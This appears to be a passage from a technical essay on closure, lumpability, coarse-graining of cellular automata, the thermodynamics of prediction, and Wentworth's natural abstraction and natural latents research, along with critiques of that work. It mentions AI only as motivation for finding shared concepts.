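They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that either one implies computational closure as long as Z depends only on the present microstate. Computational closure does not imply the other two. Their counterexample is a four-state chain that works like a newspaper that prints "heads" or "tails" every morning after someone tosses a coin the evening before. Readers see a series of fair tosses and can't use past results to predict the next one, so the ε-machine has a single state. The printer knows tomorrow's result tonight, so the υ-machine has two states, and informational closure fails. The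 printed result still has computational closure, because a single-state machine is a coarse-graining of any machine.

A related idea, lumpability, concerns when a coarse-graining of a Markov chain is itself Markovian, which most are not. The chain is strongly lumpable if the coarse-grained version is Markovian, with the same transition probabilities, for every distribution of starting states. It is weakly lumpable if the coarse-grained version is Markovian for at least one. The newspaper's chain is only weakly lumpable, because if the printer makes the first evening's coin repeat that morning's result, the first two printed results always match, and "a fair toss every day" is no longer accurate.

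Rosas and colleagues show that informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability of the causal states and computational closure to weak lumpability. The first result assumes that the process can get from any causal state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle. The difference matters to anyone who acts on a system, because an action can put the system into a state it would rarely reach by itself, where a description with only computational closure may fail. Even causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if X includes everything relevant, or if the observed probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. Otherwise it gives only a best guess from the available data.

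### Molecules in two chambers

One case study is the Ehrenfest model, a simple picture of a gas spreading between two connected chambers. At each step, one of n molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. The microstate specifies which chamber each molecule is in, and Z is the number of molecules in the left chamber.

Let n be 40 and q be one half. There are about 1.1 trillion microstates but only 41 values of Z. If 30 molecules are on the left, the chance that Z falls to 29 at the next step is ½ × 30/40, or 37.5 percent. The chance that it rises to 31 is 12.5 percent, and otherwise it stays at 30. These probabilities are the same for all 848 million ways of choosing which 30 molecules are on the left. The chain is therefore strongly lumpable, and Z has all three kinds of closure. A simulation of Z can ignore individual molecules without error. Once the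 number on the left is fixed, choosing which molecules they are gives no further control over Z's future values. On average, the excess over 20 shrinks by 2.5 percent at each step, so it halves in about 27 steps.

But many other variables in the same gas have closure too. A given molecule changes chambers with probability 1/80 at each step, wherever the others are, so its location is closed. The correlation between its location and its starting place also fades by 2.5 percent per step, exactly as fast as the correlation of Z with its starting value. Whether Z is odd or even is closed as well, although it is pure noise, changing with probability one half at every step. To exclude noise, Rosas and colleagues treat a variable as trivial if its ε-machine has only one state, as a constant's does. This rules out the odd-or-even variable, but not the location of a single molecule, which has two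 causal states.

Exact closure is also easily lost. Rosas and colleagues show that the energy of an Ising model is closed if swapping any two spins leaves the energy unchanged. The ordinary grid, where spins interact only with their neighbours, doesn't meet this condition. Imagine a large grid where every spin points up except a two-by-two block, and the same grid where only two spins, far apart, point down. Both arrangements have the same energy. Flipping either down spin in the second lowers the energy, but no single flip lowers the energy of the first. The present energy therefore doesn't determine the probabilities of the next energy.

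### Predictable versions of unpredictable automata

A closed variable can be predictable even when the microscopic process is extremely hard to predict. The standard evidence comes from elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each holding 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules produce such irregular patterns that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find the state after a million steps is to simulate every step.

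In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule to govern the coarse row. Running the old rule for N steps and then coarse-graining had to give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step. They succeeded with 240 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left with right or 0 with 1.

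For example, under rule 146 a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse row then follows rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. This happens because under rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five one step earlier, which can only come from seven, and so on, so solid runs shrink at a constant rate and new ones never form.

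The coarse version is exact but gives very little information about a typical row. If the starting cells are random, a given block has the value 1 with probability 1 in 512 after one coarse step and 1 in 32,768 after two. Soon almost every block is 0, while the irregular activity continues inside the blocks. Rule 110 is an even clearer case. It can perform any computation a computer can, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 immediately. They recorded only whether a block of five cells was 01010, a pattern that can appear in the starting row but that rule 110 never produces.

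They also distinguish two kinds of detail that a coarse-graining can discard: details that make no difference to the later microscopic row, and details whose effects may spread without limit but never appear in the coarse row. A complex rule can become a simple one, as rule 146 does, only if the coarse-graining discards details of the second kind. Changing a cell can then permanently alter the microscopic history without changing the coarse history.

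Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, raised the largest block size searched from four cells to seven and found 56 new pairs of elementary rules in which one coarse-grains to the other, all of which needed blocks of five or six cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld had argued in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that the chance of finding a coarse version approaches certainty as the blocks grow. Song and Grochow found no new pairs at size seven, but this doesn't refute the earlier argument because they looked only for coarse rules that were themselves elementary.

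### The energy cost of useless memory

There is also a physical reason to store only what helps with prediction. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) considers a small system with state s(t), such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a changing signal x(t). The paper defines the system's memory as I(s(t); x(t)), the number of bits its state holds about the present signal, and its predictive power as I(s(t); x(t+1)), the number of bits its state holds about the signal's next value.

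Each time step has two parts. First the signal changes while the system stays as it was, and this does work on the system. Then the system adjusts to the new signal and exchanges heat with its surroundings. Part of the work in the first stage goes into free energy, which someone could in principle recover. Still and colleagues prove that the average amount lost in that stage is

W_lost = kT ln 2 × [I(s(t); x(t)) − I(s(t); x(t+1))]

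where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The difference in brackets is the information that the system holds about the present signal but that is no help in predicting the next one. Free energy depends on how uncertain the system's state is once the signal is known. When the signal changes, the state usually becomes less closely correlated with it, and the work lost is proportional to the loss of correlation. The second stage can waste more energy, so adding up the formula over all the steps gives a lower bound on the total dissipated work.

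The proof assumes that the system starts in equilibrium with surroundings at a constant temperature, that its next state depends only on its present state and the signal, and that it does not influence the signal. Deriving the bound from the formula also requires that free energy never rises, on average, as the system adjusts, an assumption that *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) makes explicit. The gap between the bound and the actual dissipation depends on the signal. Quenneville and Sivak studied simple models in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (2018) and found that useless memory accounts for all the dissipation when the signal changes very slowly, but other losses can contribute when it changes faster.

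Suppose K and N are the signal, and a molecular memory holds an accurate copy of both. The memory has 2 bits of information about their present values and 1.531 bits about their next ones. The remaining 0.469 bits, all about N, are useless for prediction, and holding them dissipates at least 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per step at 300 kelvin. By this measure, the minimum for a copy of K alone would be zero. Even for a cell, 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules is tiny, since one molecule of ATP, which powers most cellular machinery, releases about sixty times as much energy.

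Still and colleagues conclude that any system that keeps a memory and uses energy as efficiently as possible must be predictive. This doesn't determine how much a system should remember, because a system with no memory satisfies the bound perfectly. The conclusion can also fail for systems that influence their surroundings. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) proves that in some environments an agent must forget some of its own past actions to extract the most work, even though remembering them would improve its predictions.

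### Closure in the two-bit world

Neither K nor N affects the other, so each bit has informational closure. The pair does too, because it is the complete microstate. The lumpability theorem doesn't apply here, since no path leads from K = 0 to K = 1, but the definition of informational closure is enough to establish this. Rosas and colleagues use that definition to show that every conserved quantity is closed. Whether the two bits match is also a closed variable, because K never changes and so the match changes exactly when N flips.

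Closure does exclude some variables. Let Z be 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and suppose that Z is 0 just after the agent has set the bits at random. Someone who knows only this gives Z a 3.3 percent chance of being 1 at the next step. Someone who can read the bits gives it a 10 percent chance if K is 1 and no chance if K is 0. (An endless record of Z would eventually reveal K, so the failure applies only to records of limited length.)

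Z doesn't satisfy closure, but K, N, the pair and the matching variable all do, so closure can't identify the one that persists. Discarding variables with a single causal state doesn't help, because N has two causal states unless its chance of flipping is exactly one half. Even if N is read only once every ten steps, the chance that it has changed between readings is 0.446, so it still has two causal states.

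Predictive efficiency does separate K from N:

| Variable | Bits to store | Efficiency, read at every step | Efficiency, read every ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 0.53 | 0.008 |
| Both bits | 2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Whether they match | 1 | 0.53 | 0.008 |

By Shalizi and Moore's definition, K emerges from the pair and N does not. But efficiency measures how predictable a variable is, not how long an effect on it lasts. Rosas and colleagues study rule 150, under which a cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours. Each cell counts towards the next values of three cells, so the rule never changes whether the total number of 1s is odd or even. An agent that flips one cell changes this parity permanently, while the other effects of the flip spread around the row in a complicated pattern. On a ring of 40 cells, parity has an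 efficiency of 1. But each row has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so the complete list of 40 cells also has an efficiency of 1, and efficiency gives an observer no reason to prefer parity.

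## Natural abstraction: the information that reaches distant parts of a system

A resistor contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but the rest of a circuit responds only to how much current flows through it at a given voltage. Wentworth's proposal generalises from examples like this one. The abstraction of a subsystem is the summary of it that still matters far away, because noise along the way wipes out everything else. In symbols, f(X) is an adequate summary of a subsystem X if

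P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for every variable Y that is far from X. "Far" can mean distant in space, much later in time or many causal steps away.

In the two-bit world, N has closure just as K does. Wentworth's condition, which concerns whether information about a variable reaches anything distant, gives a reason to prefer K.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

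- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant far away.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries.

The claims can fail separately. For example, the world could have small summaries that people ignore, or people could share concepts that a machine would never learn.

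Wentworth's main evidence for abstractability is that science works. Billions of variables could affect the speed of a sled, yet experimenters who control about a dozen of them get the same speed every time. Jaynes made a similar argument from reproducibility.

As evidence for human compatibility, Wentworth points to how people learn words. A picture of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. If any set of arrangements could be the meaning of "tree", a learner would need a separate example of nearly every arrangement. Children need only a few examples, so they must be choosing among far fewer candidate meanings. Wentworth infers that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with gaps between them.

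Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses a box of gas to illustrate why convergence might hold. Suppose someone numbers the particles and asks for the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. A perfect simulation from perfect data would give the answer. Anyone with less than that can only use the standard distribution of velocities for a gas with that much energy. A superintelligence in that position would do no better than a physicist, so both would need the concept of energy.

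Readers of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that most concepts are like energy. One pointed out that some ancient cultures lacked the number zero. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island, which need not exist, for an emergency refuge. A third reader expected "justice" to depend on human social instincts, and therefore on accidents of evolution.

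Wentworth replied that minds can use different natural abstractions. A tribe near the equator has no use for "snow", but two people who have the concept will not have slightly different versions of it. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim of convergence, because two minds could use only natural abstractions and still have few in common. Wentworth's position also requires that a capable mind can learn any natural abstraction once it encounters the relevant thing. The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Separately trained image networks often develop similar features, but in one set of experiments, networks with the same design learned different representations from the same data presented in the same order.

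### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, tries to explain which information can travel far. We can draw a diagram of everything in a room, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A line around the toaster cuts some of the arrows. The variables whose influence crosses the line form a Markov blanket, which means that, given their values, the inside and the outside are independent.

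We can draw a series of blankets around the toaster, each enclosing the last. Let M₀ be the state of the toaster and Mₙ the values on the nth blanket. Any influence the toaster has on a thermometer across the room has to pass through every layer of air between them, so the blankets form a Markov chain, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, like the whispers in a game of Telephone. For a gas in a box, the layers can be its states at successive moments. Each blanket has to include every route by which influence can travel outward. If a player in Telephone can ask the first speaker to repeat the word, the first speaker's memory is part of each later message.

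The argument has four steps:

1. By the data processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ) cannot rise as n increases.
2. It cannot fall below zero either, so if it is finite to begin with, it approaches a limit.
3. Close to the limit, each further step loses almost nothing. If M₁ holds 10 bits about M₀, for example, no more than 100 later steps can each lose 0.1 bits or more.
4. Information that passes from one message to the next with no loss at all must lie in some quantity that both messages determine exactly.

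The last step is the least obvious. Leon Lang, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proves it for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. Lang's theorem is that I(Mₙ;M₀) = I(Mₙ₊₁;M₀) if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ for which

- fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and
- P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)), with the same holding for n+1.

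Wentworth calls the first condition a deterministic constraint. If every player reliably passes on the number of words in the message, that number is a deterministic constraint.

To prove the theorem, suppose M₂ holds as much information about M₀ as M₁ does. Then M₁ tells someone who already has M₂ nothing more about M₀, and we can write the joint distribution in two ways:

P(M₀ | M₁) P(M₁, M₂) = P(M₀, M₁, M₂) = P(M₀ | M₂) P(M₁, M₂)

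Cancelling P(M₁, M₂) shows that any two messages that can occur together give the same probabilities for M₀. Let f(m) be the list of these probabilities for a message m. The two messages always have the same list, so the first condition holds. The list alone predicts M₀ as well as the whole message does, so the second holds too. Conversely, if such functions exist, neighbouring messages give the same probabilities for M₀ and therefore hold the same information about it.

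In the two-bit world, let M₀ be the agent's choice and Mₙ the two bits at step n. After ten steps, the list gives 0.554 to the choice that matches both bits, 0.446 to the one that matches only K, and 0 to the other two. The first two numbers both approach 0.5, so in the limit the list depends on K alone.

### Almost conserved quantities

Wentworth sums up the theorem by saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. This summary is easy to misread, because successive lists in the two-bit world get closer together but are never exactly equal. For example, the 0.554 at step ten becomes 0.543 at step eleven. In a long critique of Wentworth's programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner point out that a constraint can fail at every finite step and still carry information in the limit.

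Wentworth illustrates this "big loophole" with pieces of string. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one and throws the first away, then cuts two to match each of those, and so on. Suppose every cut has a random error of about 1 millimetre. With only one string at each stage, the errors would add up to about 10 millimetres after a hundred copies. But the number of strings doubles each time, so errors at later stages increasingly cancel out in the average. Even after endless copying, the average length is within about 1 millimetre of the original. The average changes slightly at each stage, but the changes shrink so quickly that it keeps most of the information about the original length, which no single string preserves.

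### Information stored in many places

In the Telephone Theorem, the summary depends on which series of blankets we draw. Wentworth (2022) tries to remove this dependence in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. Someone can estimate the speed of a spinning gear from any small patch of its metal and use that estimate to predict the motion of any other patch, but they can't estimate the position of a particular atom from other patches in this way.

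To make this precise, Wentworth starts with a set of variables and their joint distribution. We pick a variable at random, discard its value and draw a new one from its distribution given all the others. Any information about the starting values that remains after many repetitions is redundant. If someone tosses a coin and always records the result correctly, this procedure never changes anything, because each value determines the other. If the record is wrong one time in ten, almost no information about the original toss remains after a hundred rounds.

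The number of copies matters too. Suppose the variables are a stick's length and 100 people's measurements of it, each with an error of about 1 millimetre. If we redraw every variable once per round, the length will typically have drifted by 14 millimetres after 10,000 rounds. With a million measurements, it will typically have drifted by 0.14 millimetres. Wentworth therefore considers infinitely many variables, but leaves it to a mathematician to work out how the number of variables and the number of rounds should go to infinity together.

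We can apply the procedure to a long history of the two-bit world by treating K and N at each step as separate variables. Each value of K equals its neighbours, so redrawing it always gives the same value. When we redraw a value of N, the values before and after it agree 82 percent of the time, and the new value then matches them with probability 0.988. When they disagree, the new value is a fair coin toss. These errors accumulate, and after an average of 200 redraws per variable, less than 1 percent of any correlation with the original value of N remains.

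Wentworth's central claim is that once we know everything the procedure conserves, variables that are far apart become independent, whichever series of blankets we use. If information reaches distant layers, we must be able to calculate it from each layer along the way. Discarding one variable therefore doesn't lose the information, because the other layers still hold it. Wentworth says the proof has a physicist's level of rigour and expects it to contain subtle errors. Chan, Lang and Jenner could not turn the sketch into a full proof. They also note that if a system contains exactly two copies of every variable, all of its information counts as redundant, so a useful definition would have to discard several variables at once.

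### What form the summary takes

Wentworth hoped that a classical result in statistics would show what these summaries look like. If heights follow a bell curve with unknown mean and spread, the total of the heights and the total of their squares contain everything a sample can reveal about both unknowns. Two numbers are enough however many people are in the sample. In the 1930s Koopman, Pitman and Darmois showed that, under some technical conditions, only distributions of one particular form allow a summary that stays the same size. This form is known as an exponential family:

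P(x | θ) = h(x) e^(u(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknowns, and adding up g(x) over the sample gives the summary. Jaynes's distribution for a gas at a fixed temperature has this form, with the energy as g.

The original theorem requires independent samples from a single distribution. Wentworth's generalisation allows variables that affect one another, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. It assumes that the variables are continuous and that a summary of X with far fewer dimensions than X contains all the information X carries about θ. Under these assumptions, apart from a few exceptional variables, the distribution again belongs to an exponential family, and the summary is a sum of local contributions.

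This would make abstractions much easier to represent in a computer, since a program could store a few functions instead of a huge table of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that a small summary exists, which is what abstractability is supposed to establish. Wentworth also announced a proof connecting the theorem to redundant information, but later found the proof was wrong. He then told Chan, Lang and Jenner that there was an 80 percent chance the result itself was false.

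### The numerical tests

Wentworth tested abstractability in a simple simulated world of 50,000 variables, each placed at a point on a plane and connected to its neighbours. Every variable was a weighted sum of the variables that affected it, plus Gaussian noise. Noise would have destroyed all the long-range information if the weights had been small, and a single pattern would have dominated the system if they had been large. Wentworth set the weights at the boundary between these cases, where he expected small summaries to be hardest to find.

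Wentworth then chose distant regions of roughly 110 variables each and calculated the covariances between them. A singular value decomposition breaks these covariances into separate channels, each linking a weighted sum of the variables in one region to a weighted sum in the other. The number of channels with nonzero strength is the size of the summary. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* lists the five largest strengths for one pair of regions as about 598,000, 121, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. He estimated that there were around three real channels, and certainly no more than seven, and treated the rest as rounding error.

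A second comparison, between the first region and a third, also gave about three summary variables for the first region. Two of them were nearly the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. When Wentworth enlarged a region, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the size of the summary did not. The result was weaker in networks where every variable was only a few steps from every other. Those summaries had ten or twelve variables and often changed with the choice of distant region.

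This is good evidence that small summaries can arise without anyone designing them, but the count of three is less certain. In the second comparison, Wentworth discounted the fourth channel because its strength was about 2,200, while the strongest channel's was 750 billion. But covariance depends on how much the variables vary, so two sums that vary little can have a small covariance and still be closely correlated, which means they carry a lot of information about each other.

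Wentworth planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating them as approximately linear over small ranges. In the project's September 2021 update, also called *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that this plan "ran straight into a brick wall". A linear approximation describes only a small region of possible states, but a chaotic system leaves that region before returning close to where it started, and the information that survives depends on its whole path. Wentworth counted the Telephone Theorem and the generalised statistical theorem as the successes of the previous six months, and thought he was close to a program that could find the abstractions in a simulation.

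A year later Wentworth still had no such program. His attempts to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, had mostly failed. A local version of the method had worked well on a neural network that generates images, but he had not written up either experiment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the research programme occupies the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers. Even so, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that a hypothesis Wentworth calls empirical had received so few tests.

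### Whether the theorem is trivial

In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Lang found the mathematics interesting but close to tautological. His self-described "uncharitable summary" was that the probabilities Mₙ gives to M₀ are enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, which is true by definition, and that a quantity that can only fall, but never below zero, must eventually level off.

The charge seems fair as a description of the proof. Wentworth argues in defence that the theorem makes abstractions easier to find, since comparing neighbouring layers takes far less computation than working out probabilities across a whole system. But the function in the proof is a list of those long-range probabilities. To benefit from the theorem, a researcher has to find a simpler quantity that serves the same purpose, such as energy or an average length, and Lang saw no general way to find one.

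Lang also objected that the theorem varies only the sender of the information, keeping M₀ fixed and summarising messages further and further away from it. Someone who forms the concept of a tree does the reverse, summarising something nearby to predict many distant things. Even if each distant thing depends on only a little information about the nearby one, a summary that predicts all of them may have to be large, because each may depend on different information. The redundancy formulation is meant to provide one summary for all distant variables, and the overlap in the covariance tests is encouraging, but neither shows that such a summary is usually small.

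The Telephone Theorem itself does not limit the size of the summary. On the ring of 40 cells that follows rule 150, each row has exactly one predecessor, so no information about the starting row ever disappears and the summary is the entire row. If noise occasionally flips two adjacent cells together, any row can eventually turn into any other row with the same parity, so only parity survives. If the noise flips single cells instead, parity is lost too. The size of the summary thus depends on the kind of noise, and the theorem assumes nothing about the noise.

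In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called the claim that physical systems have small summaries "now basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet dealt with their dimension. When Chan, Lang and Jenner objected, he agreed that he had put it too strongly. He had been relying on intuitions from physics, where there are usually few conserved quantities.

### Finite distances and the choice of variables

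Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that most useful concepts matter only over limited distances, whereas the theorems concern infinite distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside the gearbox but not to anyone in another galaxy. Soares made a similar complaint about the redundancy version. He wanted to know what it implied about the concept of a window, but it applied only to infinitely many variables, and the world has finitely many windows. He also found an example in which the mutual information in the infinite case differed from the limit of the finite cases, so the theorem could not simply be used as an approximation for finite systems. Soares liked the aim of the research and thought the theorem could probably be repaired, but he thought the technical results were oversold.

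Wentworth accepted that the finite case was essential, and later said it had proved harder than he expected. Some progress has come from a special case of natural latents, a later formulation of the theory. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* predicts that when two observers have Gaussian data, the concepts they share lose one component at a time as the observers move apart, rather than blurring. If this holds more widely, a concept could have a definite range within which it is the right summary.

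Another objection is that redundancy depends on the variables we start with. Suppose two particles have positions A + B and A − B, where A and B are independent, A typically varies by 3 centimetres and B by 1. The positions have a correlation of 0.8, so each gives about 0.74 bits of information about the other. If we instead describe the same system by its centre of mass, A, and half the separation, B, the two variables share no information and the redundancy disappears.

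Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred description, because influences travel from each place to its neighbours. A variable that mixes the states of five distant places would be a strange choice, and redescribing each place separately does not change the abstractions. The critics answered that physicists routinely use the centre of mass of widely scattered particles. Locality rules out many peculiar descriptions, but it does not yet provide a precise rule for choosing among the reasonable ones.

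Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that mutual information ignores how hard information is to decode, so two minds could hold the same information in forms that neither can translate. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he had begun working on the problem.

### Humorous and accurate documents

Some words don't seem to describe any kind of physical summary. One reader considered a sheet of paper covered in writing. Its weight and the amount of ink in the top right corner fit Wentworth's account easily, but "humorous", "technical" and "accurate" do not. If the document describes an ancient event that left little other evidence, even an expert historian may be unable to cause any predictable physical difference that depends on whether it is accurate, yet people still understand what it would mean for the document to be accurate.

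Wentworth conceded that chaos in physical systems does not produce all human concepts, but maintained that the broader idea of information relevant far away accounts for them. For example, calling a tree's future height unpredictable describes how the tree relates to someone's beliefs about it, whereas calling the tree eight metres tall describes the tree itself. Wentworth expects a concept like unpredictability to summarise what a whole class of beliefs has in common that is relevant to the things those beliefs are about. "Far away" then means far away within a model that represents other models as well as physical objects.

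This reply may be right, but it loses some of the original proposal's appeal. Anyone can measure how far a toaster's heat travels through the air, and air currents limit that distance whatever people think about them. But the distance between two ideas in a person's model of the world depends on how that person has built the model, and Wentworth has not given a rule for measuring that distance.

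## Natural latents: variables that different agents must share

In the more recent *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) leave distance out of the definition. They take any two parts of the world and ask which variables two agents must share if the agents make the same predictions about both parts.

Very different models can make identical predictions. Suppose Alice and Bob watch someone toss a biased coin two thousand times. Alice's model contains a number for the coin's bias, while Bob uses no such number and forecasts the second thousand tosses directly from the first thousand. Their forecasts agree exactly, so no result could show that one model is right and the other wrong.

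A model's latent variables, or latents, are the quantities it uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her latent is a function of another agent Bob's, whatever his model looks like. This matters for AI because, Wentworth thinks, people's values are about latents in their own models, and an AI would have to find those latents in its model too.

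### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two parts of the world and Λ a latent. The theory uses two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent both mediates between the parts of a system and is redundant across them. The bias of a coin mediates between two batches of tosses, and the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any patch shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a variable that meets both conditions is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk from the molecules of another.

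Their main theorem is that a latent Λ that mediates between the parts determines any latent Λ′ that is redundant across them. The proof for two parts is short. Because Λ′ is redundant, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ′ has only one possible value given Λ.

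Suppose that Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent mediates, meaning that it fully explains how the two parts are related. Bob's latent then determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same variable under different names.

Conversely, Alice can guarantee a translation only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, as he did when he memorised the first batch of tosses, or he could use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. This half of the result depends on letting Bob use very unwieldy latents. If he had limited memory, a weaker condition might be enough.

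### How errors add up

In practice both conditions usually hold only approximately. The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂ | Λ), the information the two parts still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error for each part is H(Λ′ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing that part. The theorem then becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + redundancy error for X₁ + redundancy error for X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between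 them exactly. Counting the redundancy error twice, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The first batch determines its own median with certainty, so its redundancy error is zero, and counting each batch's error separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is still a poor natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about one of them. Rounding the bias to several values instead of two would account for more, but then estimates from the two batches would more often round to different values. So when agents have to estimate a quantity from noisy data, it can satisfy one condition better only by satisfying the other worse.

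The proven error bounds also get worse as the number of parts increases. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two parts, rather than each roll as its own part.

### Natural latents in the two-bit world

Let X₁ be the state of the two-bit world just after the agent has set both bits at random, and X₂ the state some steps later. Both states contain K, so K has no redundancy error. Its mediation error is the information that N's value in X₁ still gives about its value in X₂. The other obvious candidate, X₁ itself, mediates perfectly but can't be fully determined from X₂, because N may have flipped.

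| Steps apart | Mediation error of K (bits) | Redundancy error of the complete first state (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.680 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

K is very nearly a perfect natural latent when X₁ and X₂ are ten steps apart, but a poor one when they are one step apart, where the complete state has a slightly smaller error. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a Markov chain with separated timescales. Over some number of steps T, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest gets scrambled, so the lasting component is an approximate natural latent. The definition of a natural latent no longer includes distance, but we still have to choose a distance, T, when we choose X₁ and X₂.

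The choice of T affects whether K is enough to explain how the two states are related, but not whether Bob can understand K. K is perfectly redundant at any separation, so every latent that mediates for Bob determines it, even when the states are only one step apart.

### Where the conditions fail

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Many pairs of variables have no such quantity. For example, N at one step and N at the next are strongly correlated, but all four combinations of values can occur, so the only quantity that each value determines on its own is a constant. Conditioning on a constant doesn't remove the correlation, so N alone has no exact natural latent.

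The agents must also agree on how to divide up what they observe. Suppose we divide the history of the two-bit world by bit instead of by time, so that X₁ contains every value of K and X₂ every value of N. The two parts are then independent, so the natural latent is now a constant instead of K. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separated in time or space, but their mathematics doesn't require this, so whoever chooses the parts has to supply the physics.

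A third problem arises when the agents' predictions agree only approximately. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample to what they had hoped. A channel takes in a million random bits. If it works, the output equals the input, and the million-bit message is an exact natural latent. If it is broken, the output is independent of the input, and the natural latent is empty. One agent assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and the other assigns the same probability to it working.

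About 50 bits of evidence are enough to turn either agent's beliefs into the other's. For the agent who thinks the channel is broken, the empty latent has a mediation error of less than a billionth of a bit. The message is a similarly accurate latent for the other agent, yet the two latents differ by a million bits.

Two agents' predictions can therefore be close by the usual measure even when their latents are not similar. Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. A short paper reporting one decisive experiment can change how a neuroscientist models the whole brain, so perhaps a little evidence should be able to change someone's abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell suggested constructing the latent by the redrawing procedure Wentworth had used to define redundant information. They proved that latents built this way from similar distributions are similar in a weaker sense, with an error that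 grows with the number of variables. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves that if a latent is robustly natural for a mixture of several distributions, it is also natural for each of them separately.

### Whether natural abstractions depend on goals

Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry in a published exchange with Wentworth. He argued that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

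Wentworth disagreed. The particle's position is part of the later state of the gas, and the earlier state affects the later one almost entirely through pressure, temperature and volume, as long as the two times are not too close together. These three variables are therefore still the right summary for predicting the position. He allowed an exception for someone who cares only about, say, the tenth most significant bit of the position. No feasible measurement helps to predict that bit, so the best summary is empty.

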